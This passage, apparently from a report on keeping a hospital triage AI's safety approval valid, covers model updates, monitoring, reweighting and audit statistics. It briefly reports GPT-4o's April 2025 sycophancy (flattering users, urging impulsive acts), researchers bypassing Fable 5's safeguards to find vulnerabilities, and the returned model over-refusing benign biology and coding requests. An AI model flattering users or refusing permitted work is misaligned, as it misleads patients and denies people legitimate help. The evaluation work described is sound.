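A change in routine is harder to notice than a switch like this, which makes the share of empty fields jump overnight. In 2004, staff at the same hospital suddenly began to record one blood-pressure measurement more often. The models used both each value and whether anyone had recorded it, so their inputs changed even if the patients were no different. A monitor should track how often each field is filled in as well as its average value.

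### Updates behind an unchanged name

A language model can change while its name and interface stay the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March version wrote out its reasoning, using 638 characters on average, while the June version usually just answered "No". Over the same period, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

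The apparent size of the fall depends on how the model is tested. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right about 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites. The first version of the paper had tested only primes, which made the change look like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) criticised this choice in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They also objected to a programming test that failed the June version for adding formatting marks around its code, whether or not the code was correct. They thought the paper had shown a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability.

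The criticism is sound, but a change in behaviour can be enough to break a product. If the hospital's software reads the urgency level from the first word of each reply, it will stop working when a new version starts its replies with "Based on your symptoms", even if the advice is good. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because the hospital can fix a formatting problem in its own software but needs a different model if the current one has become worse at recognising emergencies.

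### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

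The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But that trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. It was therefore badly suited to revealing sycophancy, which the same kind of ratings had probably helped to cause. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to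 be subtle.

If the triage assistant had run on this version, it might have agreed with a patient who insisted that his chest pain was only indigestion. The hospital would detect this in its 2,000 test conversations only if enough of the patients in them argued for a wrong diagnosis.

OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to announce subtle updates too.

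### Faults around an unchanged model

Answers can also get worse when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the company's Claude models. One, which began on 5 August 2025, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine rebalancing of traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Customers who bought access through Amazon's cloud service were less affected, with misrouted requests peaking at 0.18%. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

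Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and users' complaints prompted the investigation. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). The full explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

The hospital would probably have missed them as well. Suppose that misrouting raised under-triage from 3.2% to 10% in the affected conversations. The overall rate in the worst hour would then have been 4.3%. In 200 test conversations, the hospital could expect eight or nine errors instead of six or seven, a difference it could easily put down to chance. Some patients would have fared worse than average, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

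A later series of problems affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. It told users, many of whom complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to discard old reasoning once, after an hour's pause. A bug discarded it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
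- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The changes were in the products built around the models, so customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. A hospital that tracked only the model's version number would not have noticed any of the changes.

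### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

An upstream model can also become unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models.

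The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the incident revealed no unusual danger, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so a customer could have switched to one within minutes. But an approval based on tests of Fable 5 would not have covered the replacement. A hospital whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have had to suspend it or run it on a model the hospital might never have tested.

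Fable 5 also came back with a new safety filter, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, users get a notice and the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the returned model also refused basic biology questions. The filter could block a much larger share of requests from a medical product than from the average customer. The hospital would have to test both models and record which one wrote each reply.

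Customers have little basis for predicting the next intervention. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the government's arrangements as a de facto licensing system for AI models. He notes that the administration had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

### Added tools and computing

Some approvals depend on what a model cannot do. For example, a developer might release a model without strong safeguards against hacking because it failed every hacking test. These tests measure the model together with the tools, settings and computing time that the testers gave it. If users later get better tools or more computing time, the conclusion that the model cannot hack can become false even though the model has not changed.

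Results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how large the effect can be. In this benchmark, a model plays games without instructions and has to work out the goal as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while an adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an earlier comparison in which OpenAI switched on two similar settings. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize for the model's score on the standard setup.

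| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

More computing had a similar effect. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with medium reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. The maximum setting also cost less overall, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves to finish the games. A spending limit is therefore an unreliable way to keep a model within its tested abilities.

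Suppose a test of a dangerous skill, rather than these harmless games, had produced the same scores, and approval required a score below 50%. GPT-6 Astra would have passed with medium effort on the standard setup and failed with maximum effort or the adapted setup. Buhl and colleagues propose leaving a margin in the safety case for later improvements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that margin would have needed to cover a nearly fivefold rise in score from changing two settings.

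François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every API customer can use, if testers report them, but rejects setups built for the benchmark. He wants to compare models fairly. For an approval, testers should instead use whatever users could obtain, including setups built for one task, because someone who wants to misuse a model can build one too.

The triage assistant's approval also assumes that the assistant can only give advice, so a nurse has a chance to correct it. If the hospital connects it to the booking system, a wrong rating could cancel an appointment before any nurse sees it. The error rate would still be 3.2%, but the follow-up calls would no longer protect those patients.

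### Pinned versions and inventories

The simplest defence is to pin the model, which means requesting a particular dated version instead of whatever the supplier currently offers under that name. OpenAI sold both the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 this way, so a customer who pinned the March version could keep its behaviour after the update.

Pinning gives only temporary protection, because suppliers retire old versions. If the hospital needs eight weeks to test a successor and gets four weeks' notice, it will spend a month without an approved model. It should start testing successors before the supplier announces a retirement date. Pinning also keeps only the model constant, so it would not have prevented the misrouting of August 2025. A hospital that runs a model with published weights on its own computers avoids forced retirement, but it has to maintain the servers and filters itself.

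The hospital needs an inventory of components to find out what else could change. Each entry should give the version, the supplier and the safety case claims that depend on the component. If the entry for the record system mentions the triage assistant, the IT department knows whom to warn before it changes any codes. Software can check the instructions, settings and guideline copies that the hospital holds itself. The inventory may record little more than the existence of the supplier's filters and servers, since developers often don't give deployers the details.

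### Regression suites

Because some changes come without notice, the hospital also has to test for them. A regression suite is a fixed set of questions that testers ask a system on a schedule, comparing the answers with earlier ones. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. Frequent runs indicate when a change happened, which comparing two versions three months apart cannot do.

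The hospital can reuse its 2,000 labelled conversations. Suppose the assistant made 64 errors in the original test and makes 84 now. If the two tests used separate samples of patients, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. Because they use the same conversations, the hospital can instead look at those where the result changed. If 40 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only a little over 1% of the time. The assistant also no longer meets the approval's criterion if it makes 84 errors. Since replies depend partly on chance, the hospital should first run the old version twice to see how many ratings change between identical runs.

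Some changes can be detected without labelled data. Even a simple monitor of reply length would have caught the drop in GPT-4's answers from 638 characters to about 4. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters.

A suite can only reveal problems that its questions cover, and OpenAI had none about sycophancy. The suite also has to use the same interface, instructions and servers as the patients. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the Claude Code bug partly because an internal experiment interfered, and the company now wants more staff to use the exact public version. A suite of old conversations can't measure how well the assistant serves new kinds of patients, so a steady score is evidence only that the components still behave as they did.

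### Side-by-side runs before a migration

Before switching to a new model, the hospital can compare it with the old one by sending the new version a copy of each finished conversation and recording its urgency rating without showing it to the patient. If the two versions disagree about 280 of a week's 7,000 conversations, clinicians need to label only those 280 to find the difference in under-triage rates, because where the ratings agree, both versions are right or both are wrong. If the new version alone under-triages 120 patients and the old one alone under-triages 50, the new version's under-triage rate is one percentage point higher.

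This method can't find errors that both versions make. It also makes the new version look better than it is, because the finished conversations contain patients' answers to the old version's questions. Even if the new version would not have asked about chest pain, it can still use the answer the old version got. A small trial with real patients avoids this problem. As the GPT-4o update showed, such a trial needs measures other than satisfaction, such as how often nurses overrule the assistant's rating.

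### Contractual notice

A contract can require a supplier to announce changes in advance, but the usual terms offer little protection. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that many suppliers reserve the right to end a contract at will and to suspend the service where the law requires it. Government orders often release the supplier from its obligations while the customer keeps paying. Customers with large contracts can sometimes negotiate better terms, such as proper notice, quick resumption of service and a lower fee if the service falls back to a weaker model.

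A notice clause that covers only "material" changes would leave the supplier to judge which changes qualify. OpenAI kept quiet about the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. The hospital would do better to require notice of any change to the model, the system prompt, the filters or the default settings. Regulators may eventually get some of this information directly, for example through the master file for foundation models that the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed.

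No clause can give customers warning of a fault that the supplier hasn't noticed, or of an order that takes effect the same evening. Solicitors Journal therefore advises customers to avoid building a critical process around a single model. The hospital could approve a second model from another supplier in advance, which would roughly double the cost of testing, or it could keep enough nurses on its phone line to manage without the assistant.

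### Systems that learn during deployment

All these defences need a fixed version that someone can test, name and return to. Most language models have one, because their weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems that would update their weights continually from conversations with users. Users would then interact with a long series of later versions rather than the one testers examined.

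Updating a model's weights is harder to undo than giving it a memory or a set of documents to consult. Developers can delete a document with harmful content, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The weights also hold the results of safety training, which new learning can overwrite.

The article gives the example of a programming assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. People who object to its refusals usually turn out to have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less, even though no one has attacked it. The triage assistant could drift in a similar way. Patients dislike being sent to hospital and may rate that advice poorly at once, while the harm from a missed emergency appears days later, and the hospital may never hear of it.

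Even frequent testing can miss a gradual decline in safety. If each night's update raised the under-triage rate by 0.1 percentage points, the change from one night to the next would look like chance. The hospital should therefore compare each night's results with those of the approved version, as with slow changes in the inputs. Even this comparison can mislead if the system also learns from the test conversations, because it may improve on the test without becoming safer for patients.

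The article suggests limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what it has learned, and separate components for safety behaviour that cannot be changed during deployment. It describes none of these as fully developed. A limit on drift, for instance, requires a way to measure how far the model has drifted, and a small change in the weights may have a large effect on one kind of patient. The article also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals remain intact after each update, but current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the model does not change.

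According to the article, this kind of learning was still some way off for the most capable models in January 2026. Meanwhile, a hospital that wants a system to learn from its patients can train a separate copy and release it as a new version every few months. Patients would wait longer for improvements, but each version would stay fixed long enough to test.

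## Applying the original evidence to the new conditions

Suppose the triage assistant's age monitor raises an alarm. Patients aged 65 or over accounted for 20% of the test conversations and are now 60% of users, while the model and everything around it are unchanged. Labelling new conversations may take the clinicians weeks. In the meantime, the hospital can estimate the new under-triage rate from the 2,000 conversations it has already labelled, by giving more weight to those with the kinds of patient who have become more common.

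### Reweighting the test results

A group's weight is its share of users now divided by its share of the test.

| Users | Share of test | Share now | Weight | Conversations × weight | Errors × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 | 32 × 0.5 = 16 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 60% | 3 | 400 × 3 = 1,200 | 32 × 3 = 96 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 2,000 | 112 |

The recalculated under-triage rate is 112 out of 2,000, or 5.6%, compared with 3.2% in the original test. The rate is higher because a larger share of the patients are now older. The assistant still under-triages 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones.

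Statisticians call this post-stratification, and they call the groups strata. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it in tests of language models to restore the original balance of easy and hard questions after some questions have dropped out.

The general method is importance weighting, which *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Let e(x) be the chance that the system makes an error on input x. The error rate in the new population is

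Σ P_new(x) e(x) = Σ P_old(x) × [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × e(x)

where the sums run over all inputs. The right-hand side is an average over the old population in which each input has the weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). The analyst can therefore estimate the new error rate from n old test cases as

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is 1 if the system made an error on case i and 0 if it did not.

With free text, the analyst can't count how often each message occurs, so they estimate the weights with a classifier that separates old messages from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a message a probability p of being new, the message's weight is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 75% gives a weight of 3. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses estimated weights of this kind to predict a language model's performance on a new set of programming tasks from its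 results on an old set.

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, 2021) points out that importance weighting works poorly when the inputs have many dimensions. For example, if a redesigned form adds the same sentence to every new message, a classifier can perfectly distinguish old messages from new ones, and the weights become useless even though the patients are the same. The hospital should base the weights on a few features that affect the error rate, such as age and type of complaint.

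### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a small part of the data. In this example, 400 older patients now account for 60% of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 2,000² / (1,600 × 0.5² + 400 × 3²) = 4,000,000 / 4,000 = 1,000

The 2,000 conversations now give an estimate about as precise as 1,000 drawn from the new population would. This is only a rule of thumb, because it treats all results as equally variable. Errors are more common among older patients, so their results vary more, and the actual precision is that of about 775 conversations from the new population.

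To get the 95% interval, the hospital adds up the uncertainty from each group. The variance of the estimate is

0.4² × (0.02 × 0.98) / 1,600 + 0.6² × (0.08 × 0.92) / 400 = 0.000068

The standard error is 0.83 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.6 points, so the interval runs from 4.0% to 7.2%. The approval requires the upper end to be below 5%, so the assistant no longer meets the criterion. But the lower end is below 5%, so the data do not show that the true rate is above 5%. The hospital needs new labels to find out whether it is, and how many it needs depends on how close the true rate is to 5%.

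What the hospital should do in the meantime depends on who bears the burden of proof. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for banks whose credit models have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The bank treats a breach as confirmed only if the whole interval for the decline lies beyond its threshold. If the interval excludes zero but includes the threshold, the bank monitors the model more often. The triage assistant's estimated rise of 2.4 points has an interval of about 1.3 to 3.5, which also excludes zero but includes the hospital's threshold. Under Wang's rule, the hospital would keep using the assistant and monitor it more closely. The hospital's own criterion is stricter because it requires evidence that the rate is acceptable, which the hospital no longer has.

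Analysts often make weighted estimates more stable by capping large weights or raising all weights to a power below 1. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), this leaves the correction incomplete. If the hospital used the square roots of its weights, the effective sample size would be about 1,660, but the estimate would be 4.3%. That figure would describe a population between the old one and the new one, and in this case it would look reassuring.

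### When error rates change within a group

The recalculation is valid only if the relation between input and correct answer is the same within each group as it was in the test, so that each group's error rate still holds. A group's error rate can change even when no individual patient has become harder to assess. Suppose the 400 older patients in the test were 300 people aged 65 to 79, with an error rate of 5%, and 100 aged 80 or over, with a rate of 17%. Together these give 32 errors, a rate of 8%. If half of the older patients are now 80 or over, the older group's error rate is 11%, and the overall rate is 7.4% instead of 5.6%.

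Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem for text. A variable may be missing because the text doesn't contain it, such as the writer's age, or because the model's numerical summary of the text has lost it. They show that the resulting error in a weighted estimate is at most

C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

if we assume the worst about how the omitted variable is related to both the errors and the weights. Here σ² is the variance of the errors within the groups and ν² is the average squared weight, which is 2 in this example and is also the factor by which the effective sample size fell. C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variable would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including it would raise ν².

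With the finer age groups, C_Y² is 0.018, C_D² is 0.30, σ is 0.174 and ν is 1.41. The formula gives 1.8 percentage points, which equals the difference between 5.6% and 7.4%. A hospital that had not recorded the finer age groups would not know C_Y or C_D. Lin and colleagues suggest judging plausible values from the variables the analyst observed. For example, the hospital could leave out the type of complaint, see how much the estimate changes, and ask whether anything it did not record is likely to matter more.

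A real change in the relation between inputs and answers is harder to deal with, and it seems to be common. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of populations from eight tabular datasets and found that changes in this relation, P(y|x), were the most common kind of shift. Breaking the original evidence down by age group may not be enough. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that moving a clinical model from community hospitals to academic ones lowered its ranking score by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

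When the condition fails, reweighting can be worse than doing nothing. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that are correct with the share of actual cancellations the model predicts. In one scenario, they increased the number of inactive customers. In another, they simulated a failed link between two data tables, which set the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero. The table shows the average error of the estimated score.

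| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The data link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Both changes make recorded activity fall. After the data fault, however, many customers with zero recorded activity were still listening to music and were unlikely to cancel. Importance weighting treated them like the truly inactive customers in the old data.

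Leest and colleagues propose reproducing a known fault on the old labelled data. If the record system has stopped sending the triage assistant a list of each patient's medicines, the hospital can delete the lists from its 2,000 test conversations, run the assistant on them again and then apply the age weights. In their experiments, treating data faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates, although the faults were simulated and known to the analysts. The hospital should therefore rule out an upstream fault before reweighting. If a software update fills in missing birth dates with 1 January 1900, the share of older users will seem to jump, and the recalculated error rate will rise even though the users haven't changed.

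### Groups missing from the test

The original test must also have included every group that now uses the assistant. If no patient in the test wrote in Polish, the weight for Polish speakers has zero in the denominator, and the hospital cannot estimate their error rate from the test. It can only calculate bounds on the overall rate. Suppose 5% of users now write in Polish and the estimate of 5.6% holds for the other 95%. The overall under-triage rate is then between 5.3%, if the assistant never under-triages Polish speakers, and 10.3%, if it always does.

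A group that was barely represented in the original test is nearly as much of a problem as one that was absent. If 10 of the 2,000 test patients were over 90 and this group is now 10% of users, each of those ten patients has a weight of 20. One error among them adds a percentage point to the estimated overall error rate.

The way the hospital chose its test cases can also leave people out. If clinicians could establish the right answer only for patients who later came to the hospital, the test would contain nobody who stayed at home, and weighting by age would not make up for their absence. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines cases where the population has changed and the labels are also selective, so the analyst has to correct for both.

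Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show why it matters whether a group is rare in the data or missing from it. They trained models on US census data to predict whether a person has a job. When the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, they needed new data from people of all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The experiment tested training rather than evaluation, but the same limit applies to both because reweighting can only change the influence of cases already in the data.

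### Splitting a change in performance

Once the hospital has some new labels, it can find out how much of a change in performance comes from the mix of patients and how much from altered behaviour within groups. Write q for a group's share of users and r for its error rate. The change in the overall rate is

Σ (q_new − q_old) r_old + Σ q_new (r_new − r_old)

where the sums run over the groups. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the hospital can calculate it without new labels. The second is the effect of changes within groups. Suppose clinicians label a sample of new conversations and find error rates of 2.5% for younger patients and 10% for older ones. The overall rate is now 7.0%, a rise of 3.8 points. The mix accounts for 2.4 of these and changes within groups account for 1.4.

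The two parts call for different responses. The hospital could deal with the first by sending more older patients straight to a nurse. The second means something else has changed, such as the model, the patients' illnesses or how patients describe them, and the hospital has to find out what.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, applied this kind of split to a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. Its developers trained it at an academic hospital. At a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't afford care, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up about 42% of the new patients.

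Singh and colleagues then looked for the variables that could explain the decline. The number of earlier emergency visits ranked highest for both the change in the mix and the change in outcomes. This suggested to them that the variable might have a different meaning at each hospital, and the two hospitals had in fact extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this data problem, the change in the mix no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

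In the other case, a model for predicting public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, and its accuracy fell by 13.7%. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and only with demographic variables gave an overall score of 74.8 out of 100, slightly better than the 73.0 from retraining it for everyone. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the advantage may be due to chance.

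An omitted variable can cause part of a change within groups. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model in West Virginia without data on education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Their analysis attributed much of the fall to a change in P(y|x). They had designed the example to have a known cause, which was that people in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. Adding education to the model raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. To avoid comparing groups that exist in only one state, their method measures the change in P(y|x) only among the kinds of people who are reasonably common in both.

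The size of each part also depends on the order of the calculation. The formula above updates the mix first, using the old error rates. If the hospital instead updates the error rates first, using the old mix, changes within groups account for only 0.8 points and the change in mix for 3.0. Both orders are valid and give the same total.

Sometimes the order reverses the conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one set of patients with raised heart rates, mortality was 3.5 points higher among men. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission raised men's mortality by 2.1 points. With men as the reference group, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, though this was not statistically significant. Quintero and colleagues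 repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the data. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression (only 2 significant at the 5% level) and in 76 with a large pretrained model (only 19 significant). They advise analysts always to report both versions. For the hospital, both versions give the mix a large positive effect, so the practical conclusion is the same.

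A decline caused only by a change in the mix of users may still need action, because the hospital approved the assistant on the condition that it would under-triage fewer than 5% of its users. An unchanged error rate for an age group does not help the patients in it who get the wrong advice. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, differences in the mix of patients do not affect a model's validity. Wang's framework likewise ends the search for a cause if the change in the mix explains the breach. Both approaches are reasonable for deciding whether to rebuild a model, but that is a separate question from whether the assistant still meets the hospital's condition.

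### A bound on error in a new population

Importance weighting gives a single estimate but assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not need this assumption. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers. For any model h in a class of models H,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

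The terms have the following meanings:

- ε_new(h) is the model's error rate in the new population, which the analyst wants to know.
- ε_old(h) is its error rate in the old population, which the original test estimates.
- d(old, new) measures how different the inputs are. Take any two models in H and find how often they disagree in each population. Half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models.
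- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in H could achieve.

The analyst can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to separate the old ones from the new. The definition ignores differences between the populations that no model in H could respond to, but d is still often large. Suppose a version of the triage assistant only decides whether a case is urgent, and its total error rate in the test was 3.2%. Suppose also that H contains one model that classifies nobody as urgent and another that classifies exactly the patients aged 65 or over as urgent. These two models disagree on 20% of the old patients and 60% of the new ones, so half of d is at least 40 points. Even if λ is zero, the bound on the new error rate is then at least 43%, which is too high to show whether the rate is below 5%.

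The bound becomes looser still when the analyst estimates d from a sample, because this adds

4 √((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of inputs from each population, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models in H are. With 2,000 messages from each population, a δ of 5% and a D of only 10, this term is about 1.2, or 120 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 2 million messages from each population. The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing what has to be true before old results can carry over.

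The last term, λ, cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose the patients and their messages are the same as before, but a new guideline reverses the correct answer for 10% of messages. The old error rate is still 3.2% and d is zero. However, any model that gets one of those messages right under the old guideline gets it wrong under the new one, so every model's two error rates add up to at least 10%, and λ is therefore at least 10%. The messages would look the same if the guideline had not changed, as with any pure concept shift, but λ could then be close to zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also concludes that a model may fail to carry over even when the inputs do not differ at all.

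Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case in practice, since there is little point in transferring a model between populations that no single model could serve. An approval that relies on the bound therefore makes one more assumption about the environment, that λ is small. The hospital could test this assumption by labelling conversations with new patients, but with those labels it could measure the assistant's error rate directly and would no longer need the bound.

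## Measuring whether performance has changed

The recalculated under-triage rate of 5.6% relies on error rates that clinicians measured before the mix of patients changed. To check it, clinicians have to choose new conversations carefully and label enough of them. They can't always infer the correct label from what later happened to the patient, because the assistant's advice may have changed the outcome.

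### Choosing which conversations to label

The simplest design is a random audit. Software picks, say, 100 of each week's 7,000 conversations, each with the same chance of selection. The hospital will also have labels from outside the audit, such as complaints and calls in which a nurse overruled the assistant, but these are a biased sample. Patients, for example, complain only if they learn that the advice was bad. Clinicians can introduce a similar bias by setting aside conversations that are too unclear to label, since those are often the ones the assistant gets wrong. The hospital should count these unclear conversations separately.

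A random audit reveals little about small groups. If 3% of patients write in Polish, a sample of 400 will contain about 12 of them. The hospital can oversample the group, for example by labelling 100 Polish conversations and 300 others, and then restore the true proportions. Suppose clinicians find 30 errors among the Polish conversations and 12 among the rest. The raw rate is 42 out of 400, or 10.5%, but the rate for all users is

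0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 4% = 4.8%

The hospital also learns that the rate for Polish speakers is probably between 21% and 39%. With only 12 conversations, the margin of error would have been about 26 percentage points either way.

Clinicians can also skip conversations in which the error being measured is impossible. If the assistant told 10% of users to call an ambulance, it can't have under-triaged them. The clinicians can label a sample of the other 90% and multiply the under-triage rate in that sample by 0.9 to estimate the rate for all users. This method doesn't measure how often the assistant told users to call an ambulance needlessly.

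The hospital sometimes learns later whether advice was right without anyone labelling the conversation. For example, a patient whom the assistant told to wait may arrive by ambulance two days later. Recent conversations therefore look safer than old ones, because bad outcomes have had less time to appear. If half of the emergencies that follow bad advice happen within three days and the rest within two weeks, a count for the last three days' conversations will miss more than half of them. The hospital should follow every conversation for 14 days and accept that its figure will always be two weeks old. Even then, it will miss patients who went to another hospital.

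### Sample size and the burden of proof

To plan an audit, the hospital chooses p₀, the error rate it wants to rule out, and p₁, the rate it believes is true. It also chooses the power of the test, which is the chance of ruling out p₀ if the true rate is p₁. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of labels is roughly

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

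| What the audit should show | True rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is above the original 3.2% | 5.6% | 400 |
| The rate is above the 5% limit | 5.6% | 8,500 |
| The rate is above the 5% limit | 8% | 380 |
| The rate is below the 5% limit | 3.2% | 790 |
| The rate is below the 5% limit | 4% | 2,700 |

The first row treats the original 3.2% as exact. That figure came from a sample of 2,000, so a comparison that allows for its sampling error needs about 540 new labels. The number in the second row is much larger because 5.6% is only 0.6 points from the limit but 2.4 points from the original rate, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. All these numbers assume that the hospital tests once. If it checks the results as they come in, it needs a sequential test.

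Suppose clinicians label 400 conversations and find 22 errors, or 5.5%. The rate has almost certainly risen, since an assistant with a rate of 3.2% would make that many errors only about 1% of the time. But the data are compatible with any rate from about 3.6% to 7.4%, so they don't show whether the assistant is within the limit.

Whether the approval stands depends on who has the burden of proof. If the hospital must show that the assistant is safe, it has failed to do so, and the approval no longer stands. If instead a critic, such as a patients' group, must show that the assistant is harmful, the assistant stays in use, because the critic has not shown that either. With 400 labels and a true rate of 5.6%, the critic would succeed only about one time in seven. Getting 8,500 labels at 400 a month would take 21 months. In that time, at 30,000 conversations a month, the assistant would under-triage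 about 15,000 more patients than at its original rate, although nurses should catch most of these cases.

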